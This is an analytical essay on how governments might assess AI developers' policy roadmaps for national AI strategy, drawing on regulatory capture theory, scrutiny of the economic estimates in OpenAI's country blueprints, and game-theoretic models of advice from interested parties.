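# How governments should weigh policy roadmaps written by AI developers when making national AI strategy

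## What is a developer-written policy roadmap, and where does it enter a national strategy?

A developer-written policy roadmap is a document in which a frontier AI developer proposes a set of public policies to a government. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, namely OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and a few others. They call these documents blueprints, frameworks or agendas. The officials who receive them are often working on a national AI strategy, a government's published plan for AI that covers investment, adoption, regulation and safety.

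Those officials need information that developers have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which uses the word "roadmap", Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Any government would want to know this, and few could have found it out first. In the same text, Anthropic proposes which companies new safety rules should cover, based on their training compute and the money they earn from AI or spend on it. The thresholds chosen would affect costs for Anthropic and its competitors.

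Expertise asymmetry is the gap between what a regulated firm knows about its technology and what the government knows. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, makes the general point that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, and that in AI those experts work for dominant companies with interests of their own. A government that ignored the roadmaps would lose real information, but copying them would let the firms settle questions about their own supervision.

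### Four forms of roadmap

A national economic blueprint is a plan for using AI to make a country richer, usually through data centers, skills and adoption. OpenAI published one for Australia in 2025 with the consultancy Mandala Partners. When it launched the plan in *AI in Australia*, OpenAI linked it to productivity, which it called an emerging national priority, and urged national investment in AI infrastructure.

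A safety framework concerns the dangers of the most powerful models and the authority a government should have over those models. Anthropic released its framework on June 10, 2026, and Rozen (2026) covered it for the news agency Reuters the same day in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*. Developers also use "safety framework" for the internal rules under which they test their own models, but here the term means a framework written for governments.

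In a consultation, the government chooses the question and the deadline, and a developer's submission is one of many. In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied in March and, according to Insurance Journal (2025), suggested among other things that the administration consider relief from state rules for AI companies that gave the government voluntary access to their models.

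A draft bill is finished legal text. When an outside group writes one for lawmakers to introduce, it is usually called a model bill. Of the four forms, a draft bill saves legislators the most work, but it also hides the most choices because someone has already filled in every definition and threshold. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had been pitching a draft bill to members of Congress, and Reuters relayed the report the same day in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

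Titles are a poor guide to the form a document takes. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) is called a blueprint, like the Australian document, but it serves a different purpose, as a safety framework for the United States. It is more useful for officials to sort roadmaps by what the developer wants the government to do.

### From 2023 to 2026

On May 25, 2023, Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published a five-point plan, *Governing AI*. The plan called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that run critical infrastructure and for a new government agency to license highly capable models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented it as partly a response to a White House request for commitments from AI companies.

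Microsoft then published versions for other places. Smith took the ideas to Brussels on June 29, 2023, and his chapter for European readers, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), refers them back to the global report. The Japanese edition of *Governing AI* has the same five headings as the original, in the same order and almost the same words. This is not improper, but a country's name on the cover is weak evidence that the authors started from that country's situation. An official in Tokyo or Canberra can check this in ten minutes by comparing two editions.

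OpenAI's country blueprints came in 2025 and focused mainly on growth. In 2026 the company turned to binding rules, but first, in January, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, addressed proposals to candidates of both parties in the US midterms. Jones (2026) described them for the news site Semafor in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*. On June 3 the company published its federal blueprint, along with a public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) that took positions on issues ranging from teenagers' use of chatbots to electricity tariffs. Anthropic's framework came a week later. By September 9, Lehane (2026) was promising to push for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Anthropic's draft bill surfaced in October.

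OpenAI therefore went from offering voluntary access to supporting compulsory rules in about eighteen months. Lehane attributes the change to a new stage in AI capabilities. He may well be right, and political calculation may also have played a part. Either way, a national strategy usually has to last several years, and one that had taken its safety chapter from OpenAI's March 2025 submission would now be more permissive than OpenAI's current position.

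### How a government makes a strategy

Most national strategies go through roughly the same stages, though the stages overlap in practice. Officials define a problem, list options, consult, draft the strategy, secure its adoption and then implement it. An outside document can serve different purposes at each stage.

A government making AI strategy first defines the problem, and that definition constrains its later choices. A government that sees AI mainly as a race with a rival state will look for different policies from one that sees it as a source of accidents or a cure for slow growth. Agenda setting is influence over which problems and options a government considers before it chooses among them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and 15 named agenda setting as a channel of industry influence, more than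 named any other. Advocacy came next with 13. These counts don't measure how much each channel affected policy.

The American case shows how early the chance to influence a strategy's goal can pass. By the time the White House asked for comments in February 2025, President Trump had already rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI, and Insurance Journal reported that the new policy was to ensure US dominance. Respondents could still argue about how to achieve dominance, but it was late to argue for a different goal.

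A roadmap is most useful to a busy team when the team is listing its options. A small unit with a deadline starts from existing proposals, and a developer's proposals are already worked out and use the correct technical terms. But the team may overlook options that the developer left out. If it works only from roadmaps that propose some mixture of company self-testing and outside evaluation, it may never discuss a public testing laboratory or a limit on the size of training runs, even though nobody has rejected either idea.

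Consultation is the most visible stage, and researchers have studied it best for US regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing a binding rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed evidence on whether comments change anything. Some studies find that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have outsized influence on final rules. Another study, covering 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. These rulemaking requirements normally don't apply to a strategy, so officials can ask for input and use as much or as little of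 it as they like, which makes a submission's influence harder to trace.

During drafting, officials settle the wording. They have to define phrases such as "the most capable models", and a developer's definition is often the only one available. At adoption, a cabinet or a president approves the text and ministries bargain over money. A roadmap can provide political support at this stage, because a minister can point to a company's endorsement or to an investment the company has promised. During implementation, agencies hire staff, sign contracts, write technical standards and send bills to the legislature. Draft bills belong mostly to this last stage. If a strategy promises "legislation on frontier safety", a company that has already written a bill can supply the text faster than a ministry can.

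A national AI strategy is usually not a law, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule, and the next government can drop it. It matters for safety because ministers use it to choose which powers to ask the legislature for, which budgets to defend and which institutions to build. OpenAI, for example, wants Washington to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic wants the government to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. A strategy could include the stronger testing body but not the blocking power. The government might then discover that a model was dangerous and have no means of stopping its release, without any vote having been held on whether it should have that power.

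### What counts as capture

People often say "regulatory capture" of any policy that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term more strictly. Capture on their definition means regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward an industry's interest, where the industry intended that result and acted to get it. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his co-editor David Moss derive a test from this. Anyone who alleges capture should:

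1. give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for an opponent to show it wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. show intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor the fact that a firm benefited from a rule meets this high bar. Carpenter and Moss compare the situation to a murder inquiry. If neighbors heard a father and son quarreling days before the father's death, the police have reason to investigate the son, but the quarrel isn't enough to convict him.

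In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterward became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that as it aged it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what Olney expected and gives no direct evidence of how the commission behaved. Similarly, a leaked lobbying memo from an AI company could establish the company's intent, and perhaps its actions, but not that policy had shifted.

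Agreement between a policy and a firm's wishes is even weaker evidence of capture. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter notes that officials may instead be representing a constituency, or that the public's interest and the industry's may coincide on the point in question. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state AI bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI publicly supports several state frontier-safety laws. This looks like capture and might be, but legislators might also have copied industry practice because they knew companies could comply with it, or because they lacked the votes for anything stronger. An investigator would need successive drafts and a record of who had met whom to tell these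 explanations apart.

Whether a developer asks for more regulation or less also doesn't settle whether the request is an attempt at capture. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI will expose the public to capture. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens regulation "corrosive capture", and they mention preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter, as one of its tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. That precedent is relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed terms on which Congress might preempt state AI laws, but it doesn't show that either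 company is seeking capture.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common. If so, finding that a developer influenced a strategy is a reason to find out how much and on which points, but seldom a reason to discard it.

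Applying the test to AI strategies raises two difficulties. The first is identifying the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that elected representatives have passed, and counting departures from statutory intent. Frontier AI has had few such statutes. Insurance Journal noted in March 2025 that federal legislation on the sector was absent. A strategy typically comes before the law, so unless officials wrote down their own aims before they received the roadmaps, nobody can later tell what the policy shifted away from.

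The other concerns intent. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how a party can gain control of a decision through the quantity and complexity of the information it supplies in letters, calls, meetings, memos and formal comments. US agencies making rules must by law consider all of it, and the law does almost nothing to make participants condense what they send. Groups with less money stop keeping up, and officials are left with one side's material. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Such a case would fail Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, though the resulting policy could be just as skewed. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring intent may lead them to miss some capture, but they accept this because they think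 false alarms are the more common error. A government protecting its own judgment has less reason to accept missing some cases, since it is trying to get the policy right and doesn't need to prove anyone's guilt.

Tran and colleagues provide some evidence on whether information capture is happening in AI. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI consultations. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than other groups' comments, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were burying agencies in technical literature. Universities, governments and civil society organizations supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. However, they measured what commenters cited, not what agencies then did with it, and their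 data exclude the calls and private meetings that make up much of the barrage in Wagner's account.

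## What do the roadmaps ask for, and whom would it benefit?

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI published economic blueprints for Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in June 2026 it published safety proposals for the United States. Readers can compare these documents, all published within a year, to see which requests come from a country's circumstances and which OpenAI makes almost everywhere.

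### Australia's ten steps

OpenAI summarizes its advice to the Australian government in ten steps. Three would build skills by training workers, students and managers, teaching AI literacy in schools and universities, and giving the public service better training and a central AI unit. One would give tax incentives to businesses that adopt AI. Three more would have the government use AI in public services, open its data for public-interest uses, and change procurement rules so that agencies can run pilots. The remaining three cover data centers and computing power, affordable renewable energy to run them, and a plan to make Australia the Indo-Pacific's trusted hub for AI standards and investment.

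Nearly all of this would either raise demand for products like OpenAI's or lower the cost of supplying them. OpenAI says openly that the blueprint "highlights the ways OpenAI can help", and it describes customers such as Moderna and Canva between the policy tables.

The tables behind OpenAI's ten steps contain 40 suggestions and deserve a closer reading than the summary. One suggestion, in the last row of the last table, is to "update and modernise copyright law to accelerate AI development". It isn't one of the ten steps, but it could be worth more than anything else in the document to a company that trains models on other people's text and images.

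Another row lists the need for clearer rules on responsible AI use as a problem. In response, OpenAI proposes a stronger National AI Centre that would lead adoption plans for each sector, and a set of tailored adoption blueprints, neither of which is a rule.

None of the 40 suggestions would place a duty on a company that trains AI models. Most of the discussion of safety is in one paragraph near the end, which covers cyber threats, disinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance. These are mostly things that people other than the developers might do with AI. OpenAI proposes no testing of powerful models, no incident reporting and no regulator. These omissions are understandable because the title describes the paper as an economic blueprint, but if officials use it as the outline for a national AI strategy, the strategy will have the same gaps.

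### Japan and South Korea

Microsoft's Japanese edition was nearly a copy of its global plan, but OpenAI's two blueprints of October 2025, for Japan and Korea, differ more from its Australian one. In all three, OpenAI asks for AI education and data centers. It asks Australia and Korea to open public data and give businesses incentives to adopt AI, and it asks Australia and Japan for energy policies that suit data centers.

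Two of the roadmaps make opposite requests on copyright. One asks Australia to change its law, while OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025) urges Tokyo to keep its flexible intellectual property rules and present them to the world as part of a "Japan model". Both requests would make it easier for developers to train models in the country concerned.

OpenAI also writes the recommendations in its Japanese blueprint in the first person plural. One reads "we will provide subsidies and tax incentives" for rural data centers, using bonds that only the Japanese state can issue. The wording may be an accident of translation, but it means an official could copy the sentence into a government strategy unchanged.

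Korea's government wants "sovereign AI", meaning competitive Korean models that run on local infrastructure and learn from domestic data. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) responds with a "dual-track strategy", in which Korea would keep building its own models and stay independent in areas tied to national security, while its businesses, hospitals and schools adopted frontier AI from global partners. This is a reasonable hedge for a country that can't be sure its own models will keep up, but it would also give foreign suppliers many of the customers that Korean developers need in order to grow. OpenAI acknowledges the danger of overdependence and wants the government to plan for it, but none of the 24 recommendations in the paper's tables addresses it.

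One of the 24 proposals would give an independent, bipartisan committee some power over AI products by having it certify AI tools for classrooms. This is the closest the three blueprints come to oversight of AI companies, and OpenAI presents it mainly as a way to keep education policies from changing with each government.

Some of the market figures are inconsistent. OpenAI puts growth in the market for AI-enabled smart factories at 15 percent a year in a table and at 10 percent in the text just below it. Its dollar amounts, $154.9 billion today and $726.4 billion by 2030, imply annual growth of about 36 percent.

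### Where A$115 billion comes from

OpenAI tells Australians that forecasters expect AI to add A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, or about A$3,925 per person. The estimate comes from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), which the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, produced with Microsoft. The consultancy Accenture prepared the research, according to SBS's *How AI tools could add $115 billion a year to Australia's economy*. iTnews' *Adoption of generative AI could unlock billions for Australia* identifies Kate Pounder as the council's chief executive at the time. OpenAI later hired her as its local policy liaison. Everyone involved had a reason to favour a high estimate, though none of this is improper.

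The analysts mapped O*NET, a database of the tasks in each US occupation, onto the Australian workforce. They sorted the tasks into those a language model could do alone and those where it could help a person, partly by hand and partly by asking GPT-4, one of OpenAI's own models. They concluded that AI could automate 22 percent of working hours and assist with another 22 percent.

The analysts then valued those hours. Where AI automates a task, they counted the extra output workers could produce in the freed time, after removing the roughly 7 percent of hours they thought workers would fail to redeploy. Where AI only assists, they assumed that it improves the work enough to earn a 20 percent wage premium. That premium is weakly grounded because it comes from earlier Accenture modeling, which found that complex work pays 20 percent more than work a machine could do. This finding compares the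 pay of two kinds of work and doesn't measure how much AI improves either. They based a smaller sum for new products on Australia's share of the world's billion-dollar technology start-ups.

The last step, adoption, makes the most difference. The analysts used the curve of internet use in Australia and assumed that generative AI in 2023 was at the point the internet had reached in 1987, 1990 or 1993. Under these assumptions, Australians would be using 13, 21 or 33 percent of the technology's potential by 2030, worth A$45 billion, A$75 billion or A$115 billion a year, respectively.

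The A$115 billion figure comes from the fastest of three scenarios, and OpenAI leaves out the other two. In the slowest, the gain per person would be about A$1,540. The calculation also doesn't deduct what businesses would spend on subscriptions, integration and retraining. In March 2024 the Tech Council of Australia confirmed to a New South Wales parliamentary committee that the research had not been peer reviewed.

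Some of the assumptions lower the estimate. The analysts considered only language models and held AI's capabilities at their 2023 level, and models have improved a great deal since then. A second method, borrowed from academic economists, gave A$85 billion, compared with A$75 billion from the analysts' own method. The true figure could turn out higher than A$115 billion, but it is still fair to criticise OpenAI for presenting the top of a range as a forecast.

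Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argued in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025) that OpenAI assumes fast adoption, although the economic effects of computers and the internet took decades to arrive. He cited studies in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but in less than 5 percent of working hours. Gal also noted, correctly, that the case studies of Moderna and Canva contain no data on improved performance.

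Google's *AI to drive $280 billion in growth for Australia* (Silva, 2024) reported research by the consultancy Access Partnership that put AI's benefit to Australia in 2030 at A$280 billion. The gap between this figure and the Tech Council's estimate may come partly from scope, since the Tech Council counted only generative AI. Even so, a range of A$45 billion to A$280 billion gives a treasury little guidance on how large a subsidy would be worth paying.

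### Where Japan's 16 percent comes from

For Japan, OpenAI refers to economic value of more than ¥100 trillion and cites two studies that it says "reached the same conclusion". It says Mizuho Research & Technologies estimated that AI could "cumulatively" raise GDP by ¥140 trillion. OpenAI doesn't say over how many years, or whether this is extra output in a single year or a running total, so readers can't compare it with a percentage rise in GDP.

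The percentage comes from Tanaka and Nitta (田中 and 新田, 2024), two researchers at the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank. In *生成AIが日本経済に与える影響の計量分析*, they modeled an economy with households, firms and a government, and split workers into those whom generative AI can replace and everyone else. They took from the bank Goldman Sachs the assumption that AI, once in wide use, raises productivity in advanced economies by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 16 percent. With that assumption, GDP in the model rose by 16.2 percent.

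The headline result is therefore close to being an assumption of the model. The model is more useful for what it shows about distribution, which OpenAI left out. Among workers whom AI can replace, wages fall by 7.3 percent and the number of unemployed rises by 7 percent, while other workers' wages rise by 11.2 percent. When Tanaka and Nitta let a tenth of the replaceable workers retrain and change groups, unemployment among those who remained fell, although their wages still dropped by 5 percent. OpenAI does recommend a large retraining program, the policy Tanaka and Nitta favored, but doesn't tell readers how much depends on it.

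The model also has no foreign sector, so it leaves out what Japan pays foreign companies for AI. Mizuho Bank (2026) put Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its payments abroad for digital services exceed its earnings from them, at about ¥6.7 trillion in 2025, and cited an economy ministry projection of about ¥18 trillion by 2035. Faster adoption of ChatGPT would increase the deficit. Japan might still gain far more than it pays, but a blueprint for the Japanese economy should have mentioned these payments.

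Other estimates are lower. In August 2026 the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) expected AI, now including robots, to add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. That compounds to between 5 and 16 percent, so the figure behind OpenAI's headline is now the top of the institute's range. Morikawa (2025) used a survey of Japanese workers' AI use and the time it saved them to estimate that AI had raised national productivity by 0.4 percent. It would add a further 1.3 percent if the people who expected to start using it gained as much as current users. These estimates are probably too low for the 2030s, because they count only time saved, and only with the tools people already had. Morikawa also notes that even small gains matter in an economy whose potential growth is about 0.5 percent a year.

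OpenAI handles the Korean estimate more carefully in one respect, because it keeps the words "at most" when it cites the Bank of Korea, the central bank, for a possible GDP gain of 12.6 percent. But it then compares this one-time rise in the level of GDP with Korea's annual growth rate of around 2 percent.

### What OpenAI has offered to accept

*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Zvi, 2026) lists the aims OpenAI set itself in its US proposals of June 2026. The first is to address frontier risks to national security and public safety. Several of the proposals would bind OpenAI, though some would burden it more than others.

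In its policy agenda, OpenAI asks Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement with the center, so compulsory evaluation would change less for OpenAI than for a developer that hasn't signed one. The center also could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, and a company with a launch date cares most about that power.

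The state frontier-safety laws that OpenAI supports, in California, New York and Illinois, focus on public reporting on catastrophic risks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Six days before it published the agenda, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the California law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that endorses a rule it already meets has little to change, but the rule still constrains it, because it can't quietly drop a legal duty when money gets tight, as it could a voluntary practice.

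The proposals on teenagers look more expensive for OpenAI. It supports age checks, regular risk assessments, parental controls, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising to minors. Young people are a large part of its market (it says more than three in four ChatGPT users in Japan are under 25), so rules that slow or restrict their use could drive away customers as well as add paperwork.

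OpenAI supports US electricity tariffs that would make data centers pay the extra costs they impose on the grid. Eleven months earlier, it asked Australia for public guarantees for AI infrastructure, public underwriting of energy storage and transmission lines, and planning based on the industry's demand forecasts, but it did not offer Australians such a tariff. Australian officials could reasonably ask for the same terms as the US.

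Other items in the agenda would bring OpenAI business or relieve it of some state regulation. OpenAI wants modernized government computer systems and wider "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defense, which it sells. It also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists.

OpenAI's country blueprints place no duties on developers, but they came out in 2025, before the company's shift toward binding rules in the United States. Timing may explain the omission, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI sends growth plans abroad and safety plans to Washington. The next blueprint it writes for a country outside the United States will be a better test, because timing won't explain the omission if that one also places no duties on developers.

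### Who pays and who gains

The table sorts ten of OpenAI's recommendations. Its entries are judgments based on the recommendations' wording and on who buys and sells what, because nobody has measured the recommendations' effects. "Rivals" means other companies that sell AI models or services.

| Recommendation | Who pays | Who gains | Are rivals hurt more than OpenAI? | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
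| Australia: tax incentives for businesses that adopt AI | Taxpayers | Adopting businesses and all AI vendors | No, they gain too | How many businesses would have adopted AI anyway |
| Australia: copyright law that speeds up AI development | Authors, artists and publishers, if they lose license fees | All developers that train models | Only those that have already paid for licenses | Any payment to creators |
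| Australia: public guarantees for AI infrastructure | Taxpayers, if demand disappoints | Data center builders and their tenants | No | A cap on the public's losses |
| Japan: subsidies for rural data centers | Taxpayers, through state bonds | Operators and host regions | No | Payments to foreign AI companies |
| Korea: agreements between local governments and frontier developers on AI in education | Local budgets, if a paid service follows | Frontier developers, and schools if the tools work | Yes, Korean developers behind the frontier | Competitive tenders and the cost of switching supplier |
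| Korea: a committee to certify classroom AI tools | The state, and vendors that apply | Pupils and approved vendors | Probably, if they are small | The standard a tool must meet |
| US: compulsory evaluation of the most capable models | Developers and taxpayers | The public | Yes, those without a testing program | Power to stop a release |
| US: federal displacement of state frontier-safety laws | States, which lose authority | Developers that operate nationwide | No | A remedy if the federal rules fall behind |
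| US: independent audits of teenagers' safety | OpenAI and other chatbot makers | Teenagers and their families | Probably, if they are small, since much of an audit's cost is fixed | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
| US: tariffs that charge data centers for their added grid costs | Data center operators, and through them OpenAI | Other electricity customers | Unclear | The same offer to other countries |

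In the first five rows, somebody other than OpenAI provides the money or the rights. Most of the proposals that would burden the company are from 2026, and two of these, evaluation and audits, would probably burden less prepared competitors more. They could still be good policy, just as strict maintenance rules benefit passengers as well as airlines with good mechanics.

The same goes for the rows where OpenAI simply gains. Faster approval of transmission lines would help it power data centers, but would also help households waiting for cheaper renewable electricity. Teachers need to understand the software their pupils already use, whoever sells it. If a government rejected every proposal that benefited its author, it would throw out many sensible ones, and companies could easily kill an idea by endorsing it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its requests at all, because officials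 can't sort requests made in private this way. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) argues that no single company should shape AI's future and that developers have a responsibility to be clear about their positions.

Sorting proposals by who would gain and who would lose helps governments decide which ones to check when time is limited. The Australian copyright proposal needs a second opinion from people who would lose by it, while teacher training probably doesn't. The last column, which covers options the roadmaps omit, matters most for safety because those options are the easiest to overlook.

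The table can't show whether a policy would work, how large the gains and losses would be, or why OpenAI supports it. A company might support compulsory evaluation because it fears its own technology or because it wants to burden its competitors, and OpenAI may well have both motives. A government can learn more from a proposal that clearly hurts its author than from one that helps, but only if it can work out the real cost. For several rows of the table, the figures it would need are in OpenAI's accounts.

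## When can a government learn from an adviser with a stake in the outcome?

Economists have modeled advice from interested parties since the early 1980s. The models are simple. They usually have one adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't, and they leave out most of what happens in a ministry. But they show exactly how much the decision-maker can believe under stated conditions, which officials otherwise have to judge by instinct.

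### Advice nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what economists call "cheap talk", which is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener can't verify.

Suppose a government must decide how much public money to put into data centers, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the largest sum anyone has suggested). The right amount depends on facts that only a developer knows, such as how much computing power its next models will need. Before hearing from the developer, officials think every point on the scale is equally likely to be right. They want to minimize the square of the gap between what they spend and the right amount. The developer wants them to overspend by an amount b, its bias.

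When b = 0.1, the developer can't be relied on to report the right number. If officials believed whatever number it gave, a developer that knew the right amount was 0.5 would say 0.6, the amount it wants. Officials would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the developer would say 0.7, and so on until officials could learn nothing from its numbers.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "small" or "large", and officials take "small" to mean between 0 and 0.3 and "large" to mean between 0.3 and 1. Officials do best by spending the middle of the range they hear, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the right amount is 0.2 would like them to spend 0.3. Saying "small" leads to spending 0.15 below that, while saying "large" leads to spending 0.35 above it, so the developer truthfully says "small". If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the developer would like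 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both outcomes, and if the right amount is higher, it prefers to say "large".

The line has to be at 0.3. If officials drew it at 0.5, they would spend 0.25 or 0.75, and a developer that knew the right amount was 0.45 would say "large" even though 0.45 is below the line.

With no advice, officials would spend 0.5, and their expected squared error would be 0.083. The two messages reduce it to about 0.031. A third message isn't possible at this level of bias. With N messages, the nth dividing line falls at n/N − 2n(N − n)b, which for three messages and b = 0.1 would put the first line below zero. The same formula gives the most informative outcome for other levels of bias:

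| Developer's bias (b) | Credible messages | Dividing lines | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |

A developer with a bias of 0.25 still knows everything it knew before, but officials can learn none of it this way.

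The developer also loses when it cannot prove what it knows. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, shows that in this example the adviser's expected loss equals the listener's plus b squared. With b = 0.1, the developer's expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could prove what it knows. So even a self-interested developer has a reason to want someone to check its claims.

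These are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which officials ignore the developer and the developer, knowing this, says nothing useful. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports somewhat more encouraging results from the laboratory, where players shared less information as their interests diverged but consistently revealed more than the theory predicts. Players in an experiment aren't professional lobbyists, though, so a ministry couldn't safely assume that a developer would be as candid.

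Officials can also learn more by asking a developer to compare options that benefit it equally. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same from selling either one. The buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and buys two-thirds of the time instead of half. A developer that wants a data center but doesn't mind where could likewise tell a government honestly which region has the better power grid, even if nobody should believe it about the size of the subsidy. Wolitzky cautions that this result may be fragile. If the developer already owned land in one region, it could recommend that region for that reason.

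### Claims someone can check

Officials can check some of what developers tell them. When Anthropic reports that its model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the people who maintain the software can confirm them. In models of checkable information, the adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker relying on such an adviser learns everything relevant. A skeptical, well-informed decision-maker may do so even with a single adviser, by assuming the worst about anything the adviser leaves out.

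A developer might test its safeguards against misuse and receive a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with each score equally likely. It can publish the score or stay silent. If officials treated silence as an average score of 3, a developer with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silent developers would then have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish as well. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would also publish. Only a developer with a 1 stays silent, so officials can infer its score.

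This stops working when officials don't know what the developer could have told them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it never ran the test. Its silence may then mean only that it has no result to report, and the officials' best estimate after hearing nothing is about 2.6. Developers that scored a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding their scores, and officials can't distinguish them from one that never ran the test. A requirement to list every test, whatever the result, would let officials tell the difference.

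OpenAI's A$115 billion estimate for Australia shows the same problem in a published roadmap. The figure could be checked, and OpenAI cited it accurately. But officials would have had no reason to ask why OpenAI quoted the fastest scenario unless they knew that the underlying study had three. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer still needs to know which charts the salesman didn't bring.

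Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers generally doesn't make up for a decision-maker being unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

### Asking a second adviser

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser to the case where nobody can check the advice. Both advisers know the truth, each knows about the other, and they speak in turn.

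If both advisers want the government to spend too much, officials do better to listen to the less biased one and ignore the other. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Listening to the less biased adviser alone can reduce the expected squared error to 0.0083. If officials let both advisers' messages affect the decision, the error is at best 0.0247, about three times as large. The adviser who speaks first can exaggerate a little, confident that the second will go along with it, so officials have to discount what both of them say.

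Advisers with opposite biases are much more useful. Suppose officials consult both the developer with b = 0.1 and a taxpayers' association that always wants to spend less than the right amount. The association recommends a figure first. Officials adopt it unless the developer names a figure at least 0.2 higher, in which case they adopt the developer's.

Suppose the right amount is 0.5 and the developer would like 0.6. If the association says 0.5, the developer gains nothing by objecting, because the lowest figure it can then name is 0.7, which is just as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. If the association says 0.4, the developer can object and name 0.6, exactly what it wants. Spending would then be higher than if the association had been honest, so the association tells the truth.

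This works whenever the right amount is below 0.8. Above that, an effective objection would have to exceed the top of the scale, so officials learn only that the amount is between 0.8 and 1. Even so, their overall expected squared error is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when they hear only from the developer.

The association can have any degree of bias, but the developer, who speaks last, can't be what Krishna and Morgan call an extremist, an adviser who would want the maximum whatever the facts. Here that means a bias of 0.5 or more. Officials learn nothing from two opposed extremists. The journal version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that letting opposed advisers rebut each other can bring out the whole truth. A government could do something similar by inviting replies to the submissions it receives.

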